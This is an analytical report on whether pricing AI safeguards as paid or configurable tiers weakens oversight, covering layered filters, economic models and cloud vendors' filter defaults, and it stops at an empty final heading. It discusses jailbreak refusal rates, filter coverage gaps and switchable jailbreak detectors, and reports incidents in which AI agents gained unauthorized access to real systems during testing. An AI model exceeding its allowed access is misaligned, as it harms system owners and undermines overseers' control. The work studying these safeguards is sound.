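# AI Safety Guardrails as Configurable Paid Tiers: Does Commercial Pricing Make Oversight Less Reliable?

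## What is sold, and what it would mean for pricing to weaken it

A safeguard, or guardrail, is any measure that stops, limits or records harmful use or harmful output of an AI system. Companies that sell access to large AI models build some safeguards into everything they offer, while other safeguards depend on the customer's choice, budget or credentials. A business can buy extra filtering for its chatbot, a vetted security firm can get a model that refuses less, and a subscriber on a cheap plan may get a model with different filters from the model on the expensive plan. A tier is a level of service with its own terms, price or entry conditions.

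Anthropic gave the plainest example in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same day, both running on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 was released with fewer safeguards to a small group of organizations doing defensive security work. In *Same model, different safeguards*, an article for the trade site ActuIA, Nachez observed that the safeguards had become the commercial boundary between the two products. Whether such a boundary makes oversight less reliable depends a good deal on which safeguard is for sale, because several can apply to a single request.

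### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a programmer uses an application built on Fable 5 to ask for code that exploits a flaw in a web server. The programmer could word the request the same way whether testing their employer's server or preparing to attack someone else's.

A guardrail that the employer added may act first. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells one called Bedrock Guardrails. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a developer applies the guardrail by referencing it in the call to the model. It checks the prompt against policies the customer configured, and if the prompt fails, the user gets a canned message. If the prompt passes, the guardrail also checks the model's answer and can replace it or mask parts of it.

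The vendor also runs safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and can block either. Anthropic trains its cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four kinds of use, from prohibited to benign. Exploit development falls in the second most dangerous group, "high-risk dual use". Both criminals and penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, do it every day. Anthropic aims to block exploit development on Fable 5 until it can better limit it to people it knows to be legitimate.

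The model may also refuse harmful requests because its developer trained it to, and other layers have to catch the ones it doesn't refuse. Refusal rates vary a lot between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get around safeguards. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

A blocked request can be passed to another, usually less capable, model, which is called fallback. Anthropic's own apps do this automatically and notify the user. Developers who build on Anthropic's programming interface (API) have to set up fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Until they do, their application only receives a response marked as a refusal.

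Abuse monitoring works more slowly. The vendor uses software or human reviewers to examine usage across many requests and find misuse that no single request would reveal. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarizes individual interactions, then checks for problems across each account. OpenAI tells developers that an organization whose GPT-5 requests repeatedly score as high-risk will get an error and a warning email, then lose access to the model if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days.

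Who is asking matters at each of these points. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk, while Anthropic relaxes its cyber blocks for customers who pass an identity check. The same request from the programmer could therefore fail on one account and succeed on another.

The layers overlap on purpose. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that no layer is a perfect defense alone and that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content. Selling one layer as an option can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what the remaining layers would catch.

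### Where the price attaches

In the simplest arrangement, customers pay for more protection. AWS charges for its guardrail by volume of text, and in December 2024 it cut the price of content filters to $0.15 per 1,000 text units, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). Six months later, AWS introduced tiers for the guardrail itself. According to its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025), the new Standard tier handles context better, including misspelled words, and supports up to 60 languages.

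Customers can also pay, or qualify, for less protection. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets approved security professionals work with fewer blocks. It is open only to paying customers, who must also prove who they are and describe their work to be approved.

Sometimes safeguards differ as a side effect of choosing a cheaper model. In July 2026 Anthropic's standard Enterprise seats included no Fable 5 allowance, and a company had to enable usage credits to get the model. Staff whose employer did not enable them used Anthropic's other models, and Anthropic sets its classifiers separately for each model. For example, Opus 5.5 passes sensitive questions in virology or toxicology to Opus 5, which has no such fallback for biology. Anthropic reasons that Opus 5 is less capable at novel biological research, so there is less to withhold. A weaker model with a thinner filter is not necessarily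 worse for the public, but an older model can also be easier to trick, as OpenAI's refusal figures show.

Finally, some vendors charge for requests they block. xAI's *Key Information*, the price list for the Grok models as of October 2026, sets a fee of $0.05 for each violation of its usage guidelines that its system catches before generating an answer through one of its interfaces. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a narrower rule, under which the company bills for a refusal that arrives before any output in only three categories: biology, help with building competing frontier models, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Cyber refusals at that stage are free. The stated purpose is to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and Anthropic picked the categories where it measures few wrongly blocked requests. Such fees could strengthen a safeguard,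 since an attacker who needs thousands of tries has to pay for them. But the vendor also earns money when it blocks a request by mistake, so it matters that Anthropic limits the charge to categories where it is accurate, a restriction that xAI's price list lacks.

### What counts as reliable

Reliability has three parts here. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that a safeguard fails to stop. False positives are harmless requests that it blocks. The third part is whether the safeguard is running at all.

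With a given classifier, a vendor can lower the miss rate by accepting more false positives. Anthropic calls the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway a "safety margin", and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. An outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, fifteen from each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked 43, including all fifteen in high-school biology, and none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test is small, unsigned and covers only one moment, but its results fit Anthropic's account. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks.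 It said the new version still generally triggers on harmful material, but gave no miss rate.

A better classifier can improve both numbers and cost less to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that screens every exchange with an inexpensive classifier and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. It refused 0.05% of traffic and cost less than a fortieth as much as a version that ran one large classifier on every exchange. Its predecessor refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs. A drop in refusals therefore does not by itself show that a vendor has weakened its guardrails.

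Whether the safeguard is on gets less attention than accuracy and can matter more. Take a filter that misses 5% of harmful requests but runs on only 80% of traffic. Everything harmful in the unfiltered 20% gets past it, plus 5% of what is harmful in the rest:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24

The filter lets through 24% of harmful requests, nearly five times its nominal miss rate of 5%. Halving the miss rate to 2.5% would reduce that share only to 22%, while running the same filter on 90% of traffic would reduce it to 14.5%.

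The 24% figure assumes that harmful requests are spread evenly across traffic. This understates the leak, because people who want to misuse a model will look for the route without a filter. If half of all harmful requests arrive through the unfiltered fifth of traffic, 52.5% get past this layer. However, the model may still refuse an unfiltered request because of its training, or abuse monitoring may catch it later, so 24% is the leak through one layer, not the whole system.

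### Four claims inside one

"Pricing makes safeguards less reliable" is really several claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

1. Customers who do not buy a safeguard go without it, and so do third parties. A company deciding whether to pay for a filter weighs its own costs. The person who receives the scam email that its chatbot helped to write has no say. How bad this is depends on what the non-buyer still gets, since trained refusals and the vendor's own classifiers may remain.

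2. Vendors loosen safeguards to win or keep business. Anthropic's data rules are a good test of how hard this is to judge. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company argues that detecting sophisticated misuse requires storing data and comparing it across sessions and accounts, which is why it began keeping Fable 5 data for 30 days. Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. They wanted zero data retention, a contract option under which the vendor stores no prompts or answers after processing them. Anthropic then designed a system, free of charge on its side, that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account, runs automated monitoring over it and sends any warnings to the customer's staff. That may turn out to preserve most of the protection. But until the system is ready, eligible customers get zero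 data retention on Fable 5 anyway, and by Anthropic's own argument its monitoring of them must be weaker in the meantime.

3. Every switch is something a person can set wrongly. The best-documented accidents so far come from safety testing, not from customers. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Researchers had deliberately turned off the normal cyber safeguards, and a configuration error had left an outside test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI had a comparable accident, in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. From later tests it concluded that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the break-in. These cases show what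 one ordinary mistake can do when the safeguards are already off. They say nothing about how often paying customers make such mistakes.

4. Buyers cannot tell what they got. Fable 5 launched with limits on work related to building frontier AI models that users could not see. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* (2026) pointed out that a user in that position cannot know whether the model failed, the prompt was weak or the vendor had reduced the model's ability. After protests Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these limits visible, and apologized. Its API now names the model that produced each answer and, when a classifier refuses a request, usually the policy area behind the refusal. On an ordinary answer, however, the field that explains a refusal is empty, so a harmful answer that slipped past a classifier would look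 the same there as one that no classifier had examined.

### The case for selling options

The main counterargument is that a single setting for everyone blocks a lot of legitimate work. The penetration tester in the example needs exactly what the criminal needs. Even after the August update, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not usable for professional biology research or drug development, and its remedy is access for vetted researchers. *Palette* (2026), a paper proposing small add-on modules that relax a model's refusals for authorized groups, argues that uniform rules serve professionals poorly and that training a separate model for every combination of permissions is impractical. It also acknowledges that gaps in the modules' coverage may weaken safety in related cases.

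A stronger version of this argument is that a separate route for vetted professionals lets a vendor keep the default strict. Without that route, each time the default blocks a biologist or security engineer, the vendor has another reason to loosen it for everyone, including unvetted users.

The other argument is that customers who pay for options could help fund better safeguards for everyone. Safeguards cost money to run, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring all of Astra's tool-using work for customers comes "with significant compute cost". The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Nachez suggests that Fable 5's price may partly reflect the work of containment, but allows that competition could also explain it. AWS's steep price cuts and Anthropic's decision not to charge for its new monitoring system suggest that vendors may see some safeguards more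 as a cost of selling the model than as a source of income.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a tier sorts customers by risk or by what they pay. OpenAI's stricter boundary for flagged accounts sorts by risk. Anthropic's cyber program does some of both, since it checks identity and purpose but excludes qualified researchers on the free plan.

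## What economic models predict

Suppose a guardrail for a company's chatbot costs $2,000 a month. Each month, it saves the company $1,500 in complaints and refunds and saves people outside the company $5,000, mostly by stopping scam messages that the chatbot would otherwise help write. The guardrail is worth having because it prevents $6,500 of harm for $2,000, but the company doesn't buy it because it would lose $500 a month.

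Economists call the $5,000 an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same mismatch for AI in general. Its example is a system that makes sexual images of people without their consent, where the victims bear the psychological and social harm.

Liability can change the company's decision even if it covers only part of the harm. If the company expected to pay outsiders $600 a month in damages without the guardrail, buying it would save $2,100 and cost $2,000. Expected damages above $500, a tenth of the outsiders' loss, would be enough. The threshold is that low only because the guardrail already saves the company $1,500 of its $2,000 cost. If it saved only $200, expected damages would have to exceed $1,800. Victims must also find out which chatbot helped write the scam before they can claim damages,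 and often they can't.

Cutting the price to $1,400 would also lead the company to buy the guardrail, even with no liability, and AWS's cut in filter prices was much deeper than this. Alternatively, the vendor could build the guardrail into the model and add $2,000 to the bill. The company would then pay for it as long as the chatbot was still worth having, unless a rival sold a similar model without the guardrail.

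### Who pays for safety in a supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In its example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents harm the agencies through fines or a damaged reputation. They do not harm the provider directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

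The game has four stages. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, which improves the model for every firm. Each firm then bargains with the provider over its access fee. Next, each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use. Finally, the firms compete by choosing how much to sell. At every stage, each player maximizes its own profit, knowing what happened before.

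Tsoy measures safety effort in training examples. The provider collects n of them and a firm adds k of its own. A firm's own examples fit its business better, so the provider's count for only n^ρ, where ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1. Accident costs fall as the total, k + n^ρ, rises, but each further example helps less than the one before. The firm keeps adding examples until the next one would cost more than it saves:

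k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), with k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here k_m is the total the firm wants to reach, λ (lambda) is the cost of one more example, b measures how expensive accidents are, and A measures how strongly the firm's profit responds to its costs. How quickly extra examples reduce accidents depends on β (beta).

If β = 1 and bA/λ = 10,000, then k_m is the square root of 10,000, which is 100. With ρ = 0.5, a provider that collects 400 examples contributes 20 to total safety, and the firm adds 80. If the provider collects 2,500 examples, it contributes 50, but total safety is still 100 because the firm cuts its own contribution to 50. The product becomes safer only if the provider collects more than 10,000 examples.

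This also works in reverse, which is the case that matters for optional safeguards. When a vendor removes a filter from its standard product and sells it separately, n falls. In Tsoy's model, each firm then adds enough to get back to 100. This is wasteful because every firm pays for something the provider could have done once for all of them, but the product is no less safe.

The provider may do too little safety work even by the measure of industry profit, because it collects only part of what that work is worth to the firms. Suppose there are ten firms, the provider and the firms have equal bargaining power, and an example costs the provider a tenth of what it costs a firm. Tsoy's formulas give 625 examples if the provider charges a flat subscription, while industry profit would be highest at 2,500. The firms would gain as a group by paying the provider to do more, but each bargains alone.

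Per-token fees, which charge for each unit of text the model processes, make this worse. They raise the cost of every sale, so firms sell less and use the model less, while a flat fee doesn't affect those decisions. If the firms' products are moderately good substitutes for each other (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a per-token fee reduces the provider's examples from 625 to about 410. The firms make up the difference here too, so the type of fee changes total safety only when the provider does so much that the firms add nothing.

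Competition has two opposing effects on safety. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. Most of that gain comes at the rivals' expense, so competing firms spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated. In the ten-firm example, they aim for a total of 100, while industry profit would be highest at 50. But adding competitors also reduces profits and the gain from any improvement. With twenty firms in a market of the same size, the total falls to about 77.

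Tsoy models ordinary accidents, such as toxic replies or bad advice, but not catastrophic risk. The main welfare measure adds profits to consumers' benefits from the product but does not subtract the harm accidents do to consumers. In an appendix, Tsoy includes that harm and finds that it does not always justify more safety spending, because safer firms sell more and so have more opportunities for accidents. The main model has only one provider. In another appendix, Tsoy argues that competition between providers would lower fees without changing safety spending, but this depends on firms bearing the cost of accidents and knowing how safe each provider's model is.

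Harm to outsiders affects the model only through b, because a firm counts that harm only when it leads to a fine or a loss of reputation. In the opening example, the company bore $1,500 of the $6,500 in harm. If it had borne all of it, b would be 4.3 times as large, and a firm that now aims for 100 would aim for 208. Which party the law holds liable matters less. In Tsoy's model, shifting part of an existing liability from the firms to the provider leaves safety unchanged, because the provider passes the cost on through its fees.

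### How a weak rule can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, start from a similar point but reach a less reassuring result. The developer of a general-purpose model adds some safety to it, and then a specialist adapts the model and adds more. The two share revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. In the simplest version, with every cost and revenue term set to 1 and revenue split evenly, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.50.

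Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, a standard the product already meets, and requires nothing of the developer. The developer then adds nothing, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 regardless. The specialist does all the work and barely breaks even, while the developer's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. The product ends up at 0.49. If the split stays even, the same kind of result follows for any floor between 0.375 and 0.50, so a badly chosen floor could cut safety by almost a quarter.

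Setting two safety floors, 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product, doubles safety from 0.50 to 1 and raises each company's earnings from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies could not achieve this through promises alone, because the specialist moves last and would earn more by doing less than it promised.

Tsoy's model produces no such backfiring. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and their omission of competition among downstream firms. For optional safeguards, the models differ most importantly in how customers respond to the vendor. Without regulation, Laufer's specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, so any cut by the developer makes the finished product less safe by the same amount, whereas Tsoy's firms make up for the cut. Which model better fits AI guardrails depends on whether real customers notice and respond when a default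 gets weaker. If they mostly don't, a rule that only requires businesses to filter their own chatbots could give vendors a reason to do less filtering themselves.

### Races between vendors

A vendor can also weaken safeguards because its rivals do or may do so, which is a race to the bottom. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race in AI. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its level of safety precautions, s, which ranges from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score wins and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

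When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each team settles on this level of precautions, up to a maximum of 1:

s = μ/(en)

Enmity (e) is how much a team minds losing to another team, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). A higher μ (mu) means that capability counts for more in the race and cutting corners counts for less. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose precautions of 0.5 out of 1, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears.

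Armstrong's model fits the sale of guardrails only in part. A vendor that loses a customer to a less strict rival loses some revenue but not the whole race, which is more like a low e. A vendor can also tighten a loose filter later, while Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once. The model fits better where refusals drive away large customers and the vendor expects an early lead to last.

In a successor model, Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three labs choose how much of their computing power to use for making their models more capable. When the labs race, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that binds all three, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is 6%. Gan took the 75% as an input from a published scenario, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and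 do not estimate the real risk. The model is about speed and provides little direct evidence about selling safeguards, because the labs' safety effort is fixed and customer revenue plays no part in their decisions.

Gan finds that if one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and risk falls only 27% as much as it would under the rule. A vendor that keeps strict safeguards while its competitors loosen theirs may face a similar problem, since the users it turns away can go elsewhere.

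But competing firms may hold back out of self-interest. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety research, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms always race. In a middle range, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When the risk is high enough, racing is unstable and the firms hold back.

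Firms show restraint in that last case because a disaster would hit the firms themselves. A scam or a harassment campaign harms outsiders and rarely threatens a vendor's survival, so for everyday misuse, vendors are probably closer to the low-risk case, where self-interest gives them little reason to hold back.

These models differ on whether rivals should be able to see each other's progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once each team knows the other's capability, because a team with a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival can respond. Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), shows that if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. But somewhat faster detection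 can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

Much of the disagreement comes from timing. Teams in Armstrong's model can't respond to what they learn about each other's precautions, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. Vendors adjust their classifiers constantly, so the second assumption seems closer to the market for guardrails. That is a reason to make safeguards visible to competitors as well as to customers. None of these models can establish how vendors have actually behaved under competition.

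### Cheap versions made worse on purpose

Selling in tiers may also give a vendor a reason to weaken a safeguard, apart from competition and the cost of running it. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) models a seller that knows its customers differ in how much they value quality but can't tell them apart. The seller does best by offering several versions at different prices and letting customers choose. Only the customers who value quality most get as much of it as they would buy at cost. The others get less, because a better cheap version would tempt the first group away from the expensive one.

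Suppose a large customer would pay $5,000 a month for a strong filter and a small customer would pay $2,000. Running the filter costs the vendor almost nothing. With one version and one price, the vendor earns most by charging $5,000 and selling only to the large customer. Suppose it then adds a weak filter, worth $1,800 a month to the large customer and $1,200 to the small one, and charges $1,200 for it. The large customer would gain $600 by buying the weak filter, so the vendor can charge at most $4,400 for the strong one. Selling one filter to each customer raises its monthly revenue from $5,000 to $5,600.

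The vendor earns more by keeping the cheaper filter weak, even though a better one would cost no more to run. If the cheaper filter were improved until it was worth $3,000 to the large customer and $1,500 to the small one, the vendor could charge $1,500 for it but only $3,500 for the strong filter, or $5,000 in all, because at any higher price the large customer would buy the cheaper filter instead.

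*Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) collects cases in which manufacturers went further and spent money to make a product worse. IBM sold a cheaper laser printer that was nearly identical to its standard one but had extra parts to slow its printing. The paper also shows that a damaged version can leave nobody worse off. In the filter example, the large customer pays $600 less, the vendor earns $600 more, and the small customer gets a filter when it had none before.

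The weak filter therefore improves safety if the small customer would otherwise have had no filter, but reduces it if the vendor would otherwise have built the strong filter into every account. In the second case, part of the harm falls on outsiders, whom the calculation leaves out.

When customers pay for fewer refusals, the incentive reverses. The restricted model becomes the damaged version, and the vendor gains by making it refuse too much. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 roughly fit this case, although Anthropic selects Mythos 5's users and does not simply sell it to whoever pays most. To the extent that the theory applies, ordinary users should see more false positives, with no increase in the miss rate.

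### Quality that the buyer cannot check

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) described qualities that a buyer can't judge cheaply even after using the product. One example was the removal of an appendix, since the patient feels the same afterward whether or not the organ was diseased. Economists call products with such qualities credence goods. The seller can supply too little, supply more than the buyer needs, or charge for something it never supplied.

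A safety filter is much like that operation. A customer who sees no incidents for a year can't tell whether the filter stopped them or nobody tried anything. A dishonest vendor could run the filter on 80% of traffic and bill for all of it. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) applies the idea to AI services sold by the token, and warns that many smaller providers have less reputation to lose. It also cites carmakers that falsified emissions data despite heavy regulation.

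Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, showed that an ordinary market solves this problem under three conditions. Customers must be alike, it must be impractical to get a diagnosis from one seller and the treatment from another, and either the customer must be able to verify which treatment it received or the seller must be liable if the treatment is inadequate. If customers can verify the treatment, prices alone can keep sellers honest, because a seller that earns the same margin on the cheap treatment as on the expensive one has no reason to recommend the wrong one.

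For a filter, verification would mean evidence that the classifier a customer paid for screened the customer's requests. Liability would mean a contract under which the vendor pays when the filter fails. This differs from the $600 liability in the opening example, which the customer owed to outsiders. A customer with a perfect vendor contract could still choose not to buy the filter.

Even verification may not be enough in practice. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) simulated such a market with language models as both sellers and customers. With verification in place, most sellers set prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable, and no customer went to a seller. Sellers with efficiency as their goal charged equal margins, but customers avoided them too. Competition did not appear to discipline the sellers. Simulated traders have no long-term contracts or brands to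 protect, so this is weak evidence about real vendors, but according to the paper, earlier experiments also often failed to match the theory. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that it also matters who pays the checker.

### When making safety optional lowers it

If a vendor takes a filter out of its standard product and charges extra for it, safety holds up when customers bear most of the losses from their own accidents, know how much protection they have left, and can replace what was removed at a reasonable price. A bank with a public chatbot may come close to meeting these conditions.

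Customers with less at stake won't replace all the safety a provider cuts. Tsoy's formula also applies when firms differ. For a small firm with bA/λ at 100 instead of 10,000, k_m is only 10. When the provider collects 400 examples and contributes 20, the small firm gets twice the safety it would have paid for. If the provider cuts back to 25 examples and contributes 5, the small firm adds only 5. Its total safety falls from 20 to 10, while the large firm's stays at 100. An average across all traffic could hide this drop, because large firms send most of the requests.

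Customers who want to do harm are the extreme case. They want the accidents that b measures, so b is zero and they add no protection of their own. The vendor then supplies all the protection, and if n falls from 2,500 to 400, safety falls from 50 to 20. A discount won't persuade a scammer to buy a scam filter. The models therefore give a clear reason to include safeguards against the customer's own misuse by default, or to remove them only for customers the vendor has checked.

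If a vendor adds a paid filter and leaves the free default alone, no customer loses protection at first, and some gain it. But the vendor may later have less reason to improve the default, because every improvement makes the paid filter harder to sell.

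## What cloud customers can switch off, and what they pay extra for

How much protection a customer has to set up depends on the vendor, because the three largest cloud companies have different defaults. Microsoft filters harmful content unless the customer changes the setting. Google leaves its adjustable filters off unless the customer turns them on. Amazon sells a guardrail that does nothing until the customer builds it into an application.

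### Microsoft's filters

Businesses use OpenAI's models and others through Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Azure screens prompts and answers for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and rates the severity as safe, low, medium or high. By default, it blocks medium and high severity content in both, according to the late 2025 version of Microsoft's *Configure content filters*.

Every customer can change that threshold. The strictest setting also blocks low-severity content, and the loosest one available without approval blocks only high-severity content. Microsoft rates bullying, advice on how to self-harm and instructions for violent acts that could cause mass harm as medium severity, so any customer can stop filtering all of these without approval, although the model may still refuse because of its training.

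Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off completely, which would let through even the most severe hate speech, or to have it label harmful content without blocking it. They don't need approval to turn off Azure's jailbreak detector. That detector is now on by default, but it was off by default in 2024, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*. A related detector, for malicious instructions hidden in documents that the model reads, was still off by default in late 2025.

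Developers can also specify a different filter configuration in an individual request, which overrides the one attached to the application. Someone who checks only the application's settings could therefore be wrong about which filter screened a particular request.

### Who can turn them off completely

For years Microsoft gave full control only to managed customers, its term for customers with an assigned account team. When a developer asked about this in *Configuring content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* (Garcia Munoz, 2024), a Microsoft moderator confirmed the rule and added that customers could not become managed customers at that time. Microsoft's instructions still said so in late 2025. Microsoft now also gives full control to customers "under an eligible program", but does not identify the program.

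Andy Bell, whose startup processes sensitive material, ran into this rule in spring 2026. In *Azure OpenAI API*, a thread on Microsoft's question forum, Bell (2026) described setting the filters to block only high-severity content. Azure still blocked a prompt in which his team could find no such content, and blocked it again after they removed everything that might be misread. Bell applied for modified filters. On May 3 he reported that Microsoft had rejected the application, giving the reason as "Unmanaged", and had said it was not accepting applications for managed status.

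This is one customer's account, and Bell did not publish the prompt, so nobody else can judge whether the filter was wrong. But the stated reason concerns the startup's relationship with Microsoft, not how risky its work is. Microsoft may have a sensible motive, since an account team knows who the customer is and can follow up if something goes wrong. Still, a small company with a legitimate need can't earn that trust if it can't apply.

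Another customer, Rehman (2025), complained in *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots* that the default filters sometimes blocked phone numbers people gave to a company's bots, which left gaps in transcripts and text messages. A Microsoft moderator suggested trying a custom filter first, then applying for modified filtering if that failed.

### A contract that rewards safeguards

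Microsoft also gives customers a reason to leave some filters on. It promises to defend them against certain copyright and other intellectual property claims over what the models produce, but only if they meet the conditions in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. A company whose application writes open-ended text must set both the jailbreak detector and the filter for copyrighted text to block. It must also test for copied material, keep the test report and instruct the model to avoid infringement. If someone sues, the company has to show Microsoft that it complied.

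These conditions took effect in December 2023. The jailbreak detector was off by default in 2024, so customers who wanted the legal cover had to turn it on. The contract therefore gave them an incentive to use more protection than the default provided.

In terms of Tsoy's model, the contract raises what an accident costs the customer. A company that switches off the copyright filter avoids some wrongly blocked answers but risks having to pay for a copyright lawsuit itself. The incentive works because copyright holders can often recognize their own text and afford to sue. Scam victims are rarely in that position. Microsoft's conditions also don't require customers to keep the filters for hate, violence or self-harm at any particular level.

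### Google's filters

Google sells its Gemini models to developers through the Gemini API, and to businesses through Vertex AI, a cloud platform now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Both have adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. According to Google's *Safety settings*, which covers models released in 2026, these filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and every later model. Google leaves them off because it considers the models safe enough without them for most uses.

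Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes built-in protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, that no customer can disable. These protections remain when the configurable filters are off, which is the default, but the customer loses a second check on ordinary abuse such as harassment. How much that matters depends on how often the model refuses such requests without the filter, and Google's settings pages include no figures for this.

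Google used to be stricter. In 2024, how a customer paid could affect whether they could switch off the filters on Vertex AI. The forum thread *Trying to understand purpose and safeguards around safety settings* (2024) reproduces the error message one developer got when trying to do this. According to the message, customers could get access either by joining an approved list through their Google account team or by switching to monthly invoiced billing. Google Cloud requires a business that wants invoiced billing to have been registered for at least a year and to expect to spend at least $40,000 a year.

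Another participant in the thread suggested that invoiced billing gave Google a legal entity to hold responsible. That may well have been the purpose, but an established company could meet the billing requirements without explaining why it wanted the filters off. In *Gemini 1.5 Pro API blocking prompt help*, a developer pointed out that the restriction applied only to Vertex AI, and that Google AI Studio, a tool for individual developers, allowed the same setting without approval.

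The developer who started the 2024 thread was building a game with AI-written dialogue and planned to offer a paid tier. Trial players would get Google's default filters, while paying players would get looser ones after confirming that they were over 18. He had found no workable way to check ages, so payment would partly serve as an age check. A cloud customer can therefore turn the cloud company's settings into a paid feature of its own product, and the cloud company has little influence over who buys it.

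According to Google, by 2025 newer stable models on the Gemini API blocked nothing by default, while other models still blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm. That default makes the old billing rule mostly irrelevant, but a trace of it remains. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes two settings that block nothing. "OFF" returns no information about harm, while "BLOCK_NONE" returns a score for each kind of harm, which customers could use to run their own checks. Google leaves OFF open to everyone but restricts BLOCK_NONE, so customers need extra permission to turn off blocking and still receive the scores.

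### What customers do with a weak default

Customer.io, whose software sends marketing messages for other businesses, shows how a default can pass from one company's product to another's. Its AI tools use Gemini to translate text and suggest subject lines. In *Add guardrails to the content AI creates* (2026), the company announced that account administrators could now adjust Gemini's filters, which it left off by default.

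In Tsoy's model, when a provider does less, firms make up for it. Customer.io instead left the choice to its own customers, who each have to find the setting and decide. This is one company, and subject lines are not very dangerous, so it may have been right that the model's training was enough. Still, two companies in a row left the filter for someone else to turn on.

A customer who does look for the setting can easily misread it. On Azure, "medium" refers to how severe the content is, while on the Gemini API it refers to how likely the content is to be harmful, whatever its severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of harm than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second sentence worse. Vertex AI uses both measures by default when a developer sets the filter in code, but only probability when someone sets it in the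 web console. A company that keeps every filter at "medium" when it moves its application to another cloud will end up with a different filter.

The documentation also contains mistakes. Microsoft says a "low" threshold flags everything of low severity and above, which makes it the strictest setting, but labels it "least restrictive". Google Cloud's documentation page lists OFF as the default for recent models, but a list further down still marks the medium threshold as the default. A customer who relied on that list could leave the setting unchanged and wrongly believe that a filter was running.

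The companies also differ on updates. Google doesn't improve the adjustable filter of a model it has already released, so a customer who stays on an older model also keeps its older filter. AWS updates its guardrails automatically and advises customers to keep testing them. Automatic updates can catch new kinds of misuse, but they can also change which requests get through, even if the customer has changed nothing.

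### What an added filter costs

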